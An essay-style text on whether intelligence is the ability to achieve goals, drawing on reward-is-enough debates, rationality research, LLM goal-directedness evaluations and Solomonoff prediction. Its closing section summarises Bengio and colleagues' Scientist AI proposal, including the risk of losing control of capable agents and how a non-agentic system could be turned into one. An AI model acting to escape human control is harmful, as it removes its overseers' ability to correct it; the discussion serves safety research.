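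For example, suppose the recovery rate is 50% both for patients who take a certain pill and for those who don't. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and keep everyone else ill. An agent choosing whether to give the next patient the pill does equally well in either case, so its success can't show that it knows what would have happened to the last patient under the opposite choice.

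Guan can therefore still imagine a very successful agent that never learned about causes the way Betty did. But such an agent would need a lot of information about causes to cope with a changing world, so he can't say that it merely follows associations that happen to work. He has to argue that it is unintelligent because of how it got or uses that information. This argument is much closer to Block's argument about the lookup table, and it is harder to support with a story about mushrooms.

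### Does intelligence emerge from success?

Even if success isn't the same as intelligence, training machines to succeed may make them intelligent. David Silver and three colleagues defended a claim of this kind in *Reward is enough* (2021), suggesting that we can understand intelligence and the abilities that go with it as serving the single aim of getting as much reward as possible. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and plan for winter. If a powerful enough learner could acquire these abilities in pursuit of reward, an engineer would not need to program them separately.

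Guan disagrees. He thinks AI has advanced through researchers adding new features rather than through one kind of machine steadily getting better. Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions with rules based on expert play. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players twenty years later, also searched, but it had neural networks that recognised promising patterns on the board. Guan argues that more computing power alone would not have enabled a version of Deep Blue adapted for Go to recognise patterns.

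Guan adds that performance is a poor guide to which features matter. In the 1960s neural networks did not seem useful, because researchers had too little data and computing power to see what the networks could do. Anyone who judged them by results would have given up on them. He therefore thinks that designers need an idea of what intelligence is to recognise a feature worth developing before it improves performance.

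AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, partly supports Silver and colleagues' view. The original AlphaGo had learned from games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, with winning as its only reward. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and it discovered many of the patterns that human players had taken centuries to find. But its designers had chosen to give it a neural network and a way of searching.

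The two sides are partly talking about different things. Guan is right that reward alone doesn't build a neural network, but Silver and colleagues claimed that a good enough learner would acquire particular abilities without anyone designing each one. They never said that any learner would suffice or promised that learning from reward would be quick.

Language models have since provided better evidence about this, although most of their training rewards them only for predicting text. Richens and Everitt describe a small model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody told it that there was a board, but it developed an internal record of where the pieces were. When the researchers altered this record, the model's predictions changed to match the new position, even if it was unlike any in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that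 a machine has only the features people build into it.

Training for reward has also produced methods of reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that it had trained further by giving rewards mainly for correct final answers, without giving it any worked solutions to learn from. The model began to write longer chains of reasoning, check its work and try other approaches. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people checking their work, so reward may have strengthened habits it already had.

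The world-model theorems explain why abilities like these might emerge. If an agent can't succeed in many environments without information about causes, training it to succeed will push it towards getting that information. Richens and Everitt point out that training doesn't guarantee this result. If two different accounts of the causes fit the training data equally well, the agent can't learn which is right from any amount of reward.

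Developers also still add features on purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that work on language-model agents has focused too much on choosing actions, and it trains models to predict how an environment will respond. Although this looks like the deliberate design that Guan recommends, the feature is added because it should make agents perform better, and anyone can accept that reason without a theory of intelligence.

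Guan's claim that useful features appear only when someone designs them in is therefore too strong, but his advice to designers is more plausible. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through decades of poor results partly because brains seemed to work in a similar way, and the networks they developed eventually made AlphaGo and language models possible.

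## Can an intelligent agent be bad at pursuing its goals?

A doctor who smokes wants to stop, and she knows better than most people how to do it. She has prescribed nicotine patches to hundreds of patients and keeps a box in her desk, but she still goes outside and lights a cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of will, which means acting against your own judgement about what is best. Smoking doesn't make the doctor seem any less intelligent, but it should if intelligence is the same as instrumental rationality.

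### Weakness of will

The doctor has already identified the best way to achieve her goal, but she doesn't take it. Better thinking would not help her, so her problem isn't cognitive slack.

A defender of the goal-achievement definition could argue that the doctor isn't failing at anything, because her behaviour proves that she wants to smoke more than she wants to stop. But if we always infer what people want most from what they do, nobody can fail to pursue their goals except through ignorance or accident. This reply also makes it hard to explain why she regrets each cigarette and asks her husband to hide the packet.

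Or perhaps she keeps changing her mind. Each morning she thinks it would be best to stop smoking, each afternoon she thinks one more cigarette will do no harm, and each evening she regrets it. Her actions match her judgement at every moment. She may not even be strictly incoherent, because she can always put off stopping until tomorrow. But over a year she fails at something she wanted on most days, so she still does badly if we judge her by success.

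The defender could also accept that smoking makes the doctor slightly less intelligent, but add that it hardly matters because she gets what she wants in the rest of her life. This reply is less convincing if she is weak-willed about everything, and also misses deadlines, never saves money and drops every project halfway through. A less clever but very disciplined colleague might achieve far more of his goals than she does of hers, which would make them another of Guan's pairs. But he might still go to her whenever he had a case he couldn't diagnose.

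Bostrom concedes that a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, which allows for people like the doctor. She reasons very well about how to stop smoking, but instrumental rationality also requires her to act on that reasoning.

### Dysrationalia

The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thought or action in people with adequate measured intelligence. *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students* describes the theory behind the term, which divides the mind into three parts. A well-known puzzle shows how they differ. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

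A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people immediately think of 10 cents, an answer that comes from the fast, automatic part of the mind. It is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Stanovich calls the part of the mind that can do this sum the algorithmic mind, and the part that determines whether we check our first answer the reflective mind. People taking intelligence tests are told to do their best and seldom see questions with an obvious but wrong answer, so he thinks the tests mostly fail to measure the reflective mind.

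If he is right, many intelligent people should make elementary mistakes in reasoning. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what you have already spent on it. Another was framing, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing.

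In a further experiment, people with more cognitive ability did avoid some biases better. One of these was denominator neglect. If you win a prize by drawing a red bean, a bowl with one red bean in ten gives you a better chance than a bowl with eight in a hundred, but some people prefer the second bowl because it contains more red beans. Another was probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, people who always guess red are right 70% of the time. Those who guess red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

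Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college, ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. In one rationality test, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like a feminist, then chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Being a feminist bank teller can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On average, people got only 2.3 of the seven questions of this kind right.

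Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated the correlation between what the rationality tests had in common and what the ability tests had in common. It was 0.54, which means the two shared about 29% of their variation. A model in which they were perfectly correlated fitted the data significantly worse.

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, Bates analysed the scores of 1,570 twins on tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. Bates, who called the reflection test "a great little IQ test", found that adding a separate factor for rationality did not help to explain the twins' scores, because general ability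 already accounted for them.

Bates also used the twins to study genetic influences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, the trait is probably partly genetic. Bates found that both intelligence and performance on the reflection test were strongly heritable, and that much of the overlap between them was genetic. They could still be different abilities, just as height and shoe size are different traits even though some genes probably affect both.

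### Why the studies disagree

Whether a bias correlates with intelligence can depend on whether each person sees one version of a problem or both. Suppose one group rates beef labelled "75% lean" and another rates the same beef labelled "25% fat". The first group gives it 7 out of 10 and the second gives it 5. If the gap is two points among both high and low scorers on an intelligence test, the bias is unrelated to intelligence. But if everyone saw both labels, more intelligent people would be more likely to notice that the labels meant the same thing, so they would show less bias.

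Psychologists call the version with separate groups a between-subjects design. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects experiments. This may explain why Stanovich and West list the mistake about Linda among the biases unrelated to ability, whereas Burgoyne and colleagues found that people who avoided it did better on every intelligence test they took. Burgoyne's participants saw both statements about Linda together, which gave them a chance to notice the mistake.

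Between-subjects experiments may be more realistic, because outside the laboratory we usually see only one label. But they don't give each person a score for bias. Researchers can only compare the gaps between groups, and they need many people to detect a small difference.

Unreliable tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. In one of Burgoyne's rationality tests, people had to ignore a stereotype and use statistics instead. Its reliability (how consistent its scores are) was only 0.46. It correlated at 0.33 with a test of completing visual patterns, whose reliability was 0.81. Even if both tests measured the same ability, we would expect a correlation of only √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.61. Dividing 0.33 by 0.61 corrects for this and gives an estimate of about 0.54. Unreliability therefore explains much of the weakness of the raw correlations, but not all of it.

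The choice of tasks matters too. Another of Burgoyne's tests asked how likely a patient who tests positive for skin cancer is to have it, if 1% of people have the disease and the test detects 99.5% of cases and gives a false positive 0.5% of the time. Of 10,000 people, about 100 have cancer and nearly all of them test positive, but so do about 50 healthy people, so the answer is about 67%. People who did better on the other tests did worse on questions like this. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out when calculating the 0.54, so that figure mostly reflects the questions about Linda and the stereotypes. If "rationality" were a single ability, we would expect its tests to agree better than this.

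Bates used only one rationality test, with few questions, so his results might not apply to other kinds of irrationality. Stanovich and colleagues (2013), for example, report that intelligence has very little to do with myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for what we already believe.

A larger study also found something distinctive in the Cognitive Reflection Test itself. Meyer, Attali and colleagues had disagreed about whether it was just a maths test, and they designed the study together to find out. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024), they gave 4,407 people eight reflection puzzles and eight ordinary maths questions of similar difficulty. After allowing for unreliability, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. But the reflection puzzles better predicted other things, such as whether people would wait for a larger reward and how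 they did on trick questions without any maths. Bates's comparison was with intelligence tests, not a maths test, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

Overall, the evidence suggests that intelligent people are better at avoiding many mistakes, especially when they can see that there is a mistake to avoid. But people who score high on intelligence tests still make some of the well-known ones.

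### Do these tests measure the pursuit of goals?

Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong has made a mistake in logic, but at most they have failed to achieve the goal of answering correctly, which they may not have cared much about. Myside bias can even help someone whose goal is to win an argument. Burgoyne and colleagues say they are interested in instrumental rationality, which they define as making decisions that satisfy one's goals, but their tests mainly measure whether people follow the rules of logic and probability.

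Some of the other tasks involve pursuing a goal more directly. A person who picks the wrong bowl of beans is less likely to win the prize, and a person who keeps paying for a hopeless project loses money. Stanovich and West found that ability was related to the first mistake but not to the second.

Studies of people's lives are more relevant. Burgoyne and colleagues cite evidence that poor decision-making skills predict delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults. In a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, poor decision-making skills predicted bad outcomes even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Hardly anyone wants to go bankrupt, so this is some evidence that people of equal measured intelligence differ in how well they reach their goals. It doesn't show that bad decisions caused the bankruptcies,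 because poverty might make it harder both to do well on the tests and to avoid bankruptcy.

None of these studies can settle whether intelligence is instrumental rationality, because they all use conventional tests to measure intelligence. If intelligence is success in reaching goals, someone who scores very highly but ruins her life is less intelligent than her score suggests. According to the British Psychological Society article, many conceptions of intelligence include adaptive decision-making, but common intelligence tests have no questions like those used to measure it. A defender of the definition could conclude that the tests are at fault and that we need better ones.

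Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and the ability to achieve goals would not show that they are the same thing. Guan's distinction between identity and emergence allows two things to always occur together without being identical.

The studies are still useful, because we can judge that someone is intelligent without an intelligence test. People who do well on these tests tend to learn quickly, explain things clearly and solve problems that others find difficult. If some of them regularly waste money on hopeless projects, a defender of the definition has to say that they are less intelligent than everyone who knows them believes. That could be true, but the definition would then lose some of its support from ordinary usage.

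### Knowing and doing in language models

Researchers can test a language model hundreds of times on the same problem, and can find out what it is able to do before they see what it does. This makes it easier to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it like this:

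goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed to take several and average them. Suppose picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 if it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

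Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any more.

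This looks very much like weakness of will, but there are other possible explanations. Everitt and colleagues ruled out one, that the models do worse simply because they have more text to process. They also point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may then be pursuing those aims instead of the one in its instructions, just as the doctor's desire to smoke might be stronger than her desire to stop.

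*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises the difficulty that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks ability, not because it lacks goal-directedness. It proposes studying the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Researchers can try to decode from this activity how the model represents its surroundings and its planned moves, and then check whether its actions make sense given that information.

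Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, compared the actions of a model, Gemma2 27B, with its own written reasoning. On each of 50 turns, the model could press one of several buttons, each with a different average reward. To do well, a player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have given high rewards so far. In a standard method, the player adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for buttons tried less often, and then presses the button with the highest total.

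The researchers asked the model to write out this method, do the calculation and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The model seems to have known what to do and done something else, although "known" may be too strong. The doctor who decides that she ought to stop smoking is the same person who lights the cigarette, and her judgement at least makes her feel guilty. A language model might write out a correct calculation because the instructions call for one, but choose a button mostly based on which buttons have given good rewards. Its problem would then be closer to that of a student who copies out a method without using it.

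The model improved when the researchers had it try every button once at the start, and it did almost as well as the standard method. They also trained smaller versions of the model by rewarding good results, which made them explore more, but still too little.

All these models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the environment's replies, and Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the best current systems fail in this way. One intelligent agent that fails to use what it knows would still be enough for a counterexample, but someone who doubts that Gemma2 was intelligent will not accept it as one.

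### Are more capable models more coherent?

If intelligence is instrumental rationality, we might expect more capable systems to pursue their goals more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times each and dividing their errors into two parts. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another:

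error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 9, 11, 13, 15 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| C | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

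Model A always makes the same mistake, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while Model C pursues the right goal inconsistently.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, more of the error came from variance in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

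As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more coherent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, which means they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

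The larger models made fewer errors overall, so this result doesn't show that cleverer systems are worse at pursuing goals. If model B in the table lost its bias, it would do as well as model C. Its total error would fall from 9 to 5, while its error-incoherence would rise from 0.56 to 1. Someone who equates intelligence with success can say that the larger models are more successful and more intelligent, and that their remaining mistakes happen to be less systematic.

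This incoherence also differs from that of the man who sat singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel, because his intentions conflicted at a single moment. Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts at the same question, and a model could be perfectly consistent within each attempt and still reach a different answer every time.

The same paper includes a survey that seems to be stronger evidence against equating intelligence with the ability to achieve goals. One group of people ranked various humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. The more intelligent the first group thought an entity was, the less coherent the second group tended to think it was. These are only impressions, and a person with many goals may look less coherent than a beetle with two, even if she pursues each one well.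 But the rankings suggest that people don't ordinarily think of intelligence as the single-minded pursuit of a goal.

### Intelligence as a capacity

The best reply to all these cases is that intelligence is a capacity, and people can have a capacity without using it. A pianist who is asleep or refuses to perform still has the ability to play. Similarly, the doctor can work out how to reach her goals, whether or not she acts on her conclusions.

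There is good evidence that people's usual performance can differ widely from their abilities. In 1988 the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli found that supermarket cashiers' speed when they tried their hardest predicted very poorly how fast they usually worked. In Meyer's study, people at first solved an average of 2.7 of the eight reflection puzzles, then 3.9 after the researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. They could therefore solve nearly a quarter of the puzzles they had first got wrong, although being told that the obvious answer was wrong was a useful hint.

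But if intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals, the reply doesn't always work. Suppose someone offers the doctor a million pounds to go a month without a cigarette. If she manages it easily, she had the capacity all along. If she tries as hard as she can and fails, she lacked the capacity to achieve this goal, and the definition implies that she is less intelligent than if she had succeeded. But her failure would show how addicted she is, and we would have no reason to change our opinion of her intelligence.

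The capacity therefore has to be a capacity for reasoning about means, as Bostrom says. The doctor has it even if she can't stop smoking. In Guan's general formula, S selects what to assess about an agent. We could express this idea by letting S select an imaginary version of the agent that always acts on its own conclusions. An imaginary Gemma2 that always pressed the button its calculation favoured would do far better than the real one.

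We would have to limit what else we improve in the imaginary version. If it also checked every conclusion twice and never got tired, almost anyone might count as highly intelligent. It is also not always clear where reasoning stops and acting on it begins. When Gemini 1.5 Pro decided to go ahead without more measurements, it may have failed to act on a good plan or made a bad one.

Legg and Hutter can't use this reply, because on their measure an agent that works out the best action and then takes another gets the same score as one that never worked it out.

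Those who can use this reply can explain why the doctor is intelligent, but doing so separates intelligence from instrumental rationality. She has the full capacity but is still irrational, because she doesn't take the means to her end. Intelligence would then be one of several things, such as self-control, that help us to be instrumentally rational. It would also be harder to measure by results, because a person's record of success may be a poor guide to how well she can reason, just as the cashiers' usual speed is a poor guide to how fast they can work.

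## Can there be intelligence without goals or the power to act?

The doctor who smokes could act on her conclusions, but some people can't act on theirs. In 1995 a stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed. He could still move his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking when someone reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. This method seems to have let him show the intelligence he already had, but if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it made him much more intelligent.

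A person could lose the ability to act, even to blink, and still be just as intelligent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes someone with locked-in syndrome as having no "affordances", meaning that she can do nothing to affect the world, however intelligent she is.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence can still give a paralysed thinker a high score. In their model, an agent is only a rule for choosing which signals to send out, so we can treat her body as part of the environment, and in many of the environments the measure covers, the body works. But her brain must keep sending signals, as it usually does in locked-in syndrome. If it never sent any, she would get the same score as a stone, because she would do nothing in every environment.

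### The Weather Watchers and the bored child

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground. They think, feel and care about the weather, but they have no disposition to act. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), people with certain neurological injuries might also be able to feel but have no disposition to act.

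Strawson used this story to argue that we can want things without being disposed to do anything about them, but we can also use it to test definitions of intelligence. Suppose one Weather Watcher notices that rain usually follows a west wind, and another watches the same sky for fifty years without noticing any pattern. The first seems more intelligent, but neither ever achieves anything. If we judge them by their actual success, we have to rank them equally.

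Whether the Weather Watchers want anything depends on what wanting is. On the most widely held theory, wanting something means being disposed to act to get it, so the Weather Watchers, who cannot act, want nothing. Strawson thinks pleasure matters more, so a Weather Watcher who would enjoy sunshine can want it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, replies that pleasure is no more essential than action. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who no longer feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them, which he thinks is the core of wanting.

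Roughley says that his Weather Watchers could not lose the capacity to believe, because wanting something to be the case requires an idea of what it is for something to be the case. But he suggests that belief may not depend on wanting. If he is right, we could take away their standards too, and be left with beings who understand the weather and want nothing. Either way, the Weather Watchers pursue nothing in the outside world.

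A more ordinary case is a bored child taking Raven's progressive matrices, a test of reasoning. Each problem shows a series of simple shapes, such as a circle in a box and then a circle with a cross in it, and she has to choose the shape that continues the pattern. She could solve every problem, but she doesn't care about the test and ticks answers at random, so we can't judge how well she can reason from her terrible score.

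### Does unobservable intelligence matter?

Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

That may be a good reason to ignore the Weather Watchers, but it doesn't show that they are unintelligent. If the concession is right, being intelligent is different from achieving goals, even if only achieving goals is useful.

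We can also sometimes observe thought without behaviour. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. A brain scan showed activity like that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Better scans might one day show which of two Weather Watchers had noticed the pattern in the rain.

Something can also have practical consequences without having goals. Suppose a computer only prints the probability of rain tomorrow. Anyone can check its forecasts, and farmers might pay for them. Legg and Hutter's reply applies to a thinker that produces no output, but not to this machine.

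### What would the agent do if it had a goal?

A better reply is that abilities are conditional. On the simplest version of this view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The bored child would solve the problems if she tried, so she has the ability to solve them.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to this analysis. Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets and having a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they reminded him of drops of blood. If he chose a red sweet, he would take it, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he seems unable to take one.

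Lehrer's objection is weaker against a definition of intelligence. A child who is too afraid of tests to start one is no less intelligent for it, just as the doctor is no less intelligent for being addicted. Her intelligence depends on how well she would reason if she did start.

Another counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the simple analysis implies that she lacked the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Romy Jaster with one solution, which is to require that a person succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. This fits well with defining intelligence as success across many environments.

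The paralysed thinker would fail if she tried to raise her arm, so we have to ask what she would do if she also had the means to act. We normally talk about abilities this way. A trained tennis player still has the general ability to serve when she is miles from a court and has no racket. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you struck it. Paralysis could hide intelligence the way the packaging hides the glass's fragility.

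### Beings that would have to become agents

This reply is harder to apply to the Weather Watchers, because they have never had any disposition to act. We would have to ask what they would do if they were agents, and Strawson does not allow this kind of question about dispositions. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, illustrates why with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A pile of the same chemicals as his body would also applaud if someone first arranged them into a person like him, but the pile has no disposition to applaud now.

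On this view, a Weather Watcher has at most a disposition to acquire other dispositions. We often distinguish between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire it, as when we say that a baby can't speak French even though she could learn. Milligan notes that some of Strawson's critics nevertheless consider this distinction a quibble.

Milligan would also rule out changes in what someone thinks desirable. Otherwise, he points out, we could say that Gandhi had a disposition to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to think it was good. But an ability is different from an inclination. Gandhi was presumably able to kill someone, although he was not at all inclined to. So the restriction doesn't show that the bored child, who would solve the problems only if she came to care about them, is unable to solve them.

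The conditional reply faces a worse problem if a Weather Watcher could not have a goal without becoming a different being. The condition in "It would succeed if it had a goal" would then be impossible, and on the usual theories of such conditionals, any conditional with an impossible condition is true. A stone that could never have goals would therefore pass the test too.

A defender of the goal-achievement definition could instead compare what different beings would contribute to the agents we made from them. Suppose we gave both Weather Watchers similar bodies and the same desire to keep their washing dry. The one who had noticed that rain follows a west wind would do better. Since we added the same things to both, the difference must come from what they already had. With the pile of chemicals, whoever arranged it into a person supplied all the intelligence. This comparison works even if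 the resulting agents were new beings, much as we could compare two pieces of wood by making a violin of the same design from each.

But if the new agents' success is evidence of something that the Weather Watchers already had, then intelligence is that thing, and success is only a way to detect it. One candidate is understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts speaking French as an ability, but calls understanding French a power and not an ability, because understanding a sentence isn't typically an action. If intelligence is partly a power to understand, then defining it as an ability to achieve goals leaves part of it out.

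### Prediction without action

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal system meant only to predict, not to act. It takes every computer program that would produce the data seen so far and gives each one a weight, halving the weight for every extra bit of the program's length. It then predicts what comes next by combining the programs' predictions according to their weights.

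Suppose the data so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, and only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and keeps alternating, so it predicts 0. The other is 8 bits long and prints only 1s from now on. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability that the next number is 0 is

(1/32) ÷ (1/32 + 1/256) = 8/9

If the next number is 0, the second program no longer fits the data, so the predictor discards it. As long as some computable process produces the data, the predictor's squared errors add up to a finite total, even if the sequence never ends. No computer could run Solomonoff's method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to check.

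Solomonoff's predictor has no reward and chooses no actions. AIXI learns about the world in the same way, but it also uses its predictions to choose actions that will bring it reward.

Legg and Hutter say they would like to measure the intelligence of prediction algorithms. They could do this by treating each prediction as an action and rewarding the correct ones. But most of their environments don't reward correct predictions. In chess, for example, a program that only predicted its opponent's moves would never make a legal move of its own. Solomonoff's predictor would therefore get a low score, although it learns as well as AIXI does.

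Someone who thinks of intelligence as conditional can say that the predictor would be as successful as AIXI if it had a goal and a way to choose actions. But choosing actions includes planning, which Bostrom counts as part of intelligence. If Bostrom is right, the predictor has only part of what makes AIXI intelligent, though that still seems enough to make it more intelligent than a stone.

### Is prediction a goal?

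A defender of the goal-achievement definition could argue that these predictors have the goal of predicting accurately, because their designers built or trained them to do so. But something can have a purpose without pursuing it. Evolution shaped the heart to pump blood, and a heart can do this well or badly, but it doesn't choose means to that end. Counting every standard of success as a goal would mean that hearts have goals too.

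Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed by this test because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary predictor is not, because it has no preference among the outcomes it predicts. For example, a standard training method penalises a weather forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains on 70% of days like today, the forecaster minimises its average penalty by giving rain a probability of 70%, not by favouring rain or dry weather.

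If the trainers counted every rainy day twice, the best forecast would be 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 82%. Bengio and colleagues would say this forecaster has a preference. It is a very weak sort of preference, since the forecaster still does nothing to make it rain.

A clearer sign of a goal is a willingness to use other means to reach it. Someone whose goal was to predict house fires correctly could predict one and then start it. A system that only predicts would not evaluate that option, because it calculates what will happen without choosing among ways to make its predictions correct.

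Human thinkers, by contrast, often choose what to think about. Milligan notes that Strawson considered only public behaviour, not mental actions such as doing arithmetic in your head. A Weather Watcher who wanted to know whether it would rain could try one line of thought, give it up and try another. She would be choosing means to an end, so we could call her instrumentally rational even though she never moved.

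This is probably the best defence of the goal-achievement definition against the paralysed thinker and many of the Weather Watchers. Any thinker with limited time has to ignore most of what she could think about, and it is hard to see how she would do this well if she didn't care about anything. But the defence works less well for a being to whom correct predictions simply occur, or for Solomonoff's predictor, which considers every program and so never has to choose. Legg and Hutter can't use this defence, because in their model the reward always comes from outside the agent.

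### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose building a very capable AI system with no goals. They worry that people could lose control of highly capable AI agents, and argue that a system needs intelligence, affordances (the power to act) and goal-directedness to pose this danger. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, so a system could have it without the other two.

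The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have two parts. The first would produce theories about what causes what and estimate how likely each theory is. The second would take a question and a possible answer, and use the theories to work out the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.6 and gives a drug a 90% chance of working, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.4 and gives it a 20% chance. The system would calculate the probability that the drug works as (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.62.

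Bengio and colleagues think that a language model trained only to predict human writing has no goals either, but that developers usually give it some through further training. Such a model also predicts what people would write, which may be a lie or a mistake. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true, treating its truth as one possible cause of someone making it.

Scientist AI's designers argue that an agent needs some lasting record of what it values in order to pursue those values, so the system would answer each question separately and have no persistent goals. Ideally, its training would also leave only one correct probability for each answer, so it couldn't choose answers based on their effects.

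This would not be quite true of a real system, because a neural network with limited computing power can only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to improve the approximation, but they acknowledge that goal-directed behaviour might still emerge in unexpected ways.

Predictions can also affect what they predict, as election forecasts may do. Suppose a bank will fail if the system predicts that it will, because customers will withdraw their money, but will survive if the system says it is safe. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give, and the system's answer would decide what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This removes the ambiguity, but the answer may be wrong about the real world,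 where people read the forecast.

The most obvious danger is that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, tell it what happened, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues say this could even happen by accident. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block any answer whose probability of causing harm is too high, but they don't think technical measures will be enough without laws and international agreements.

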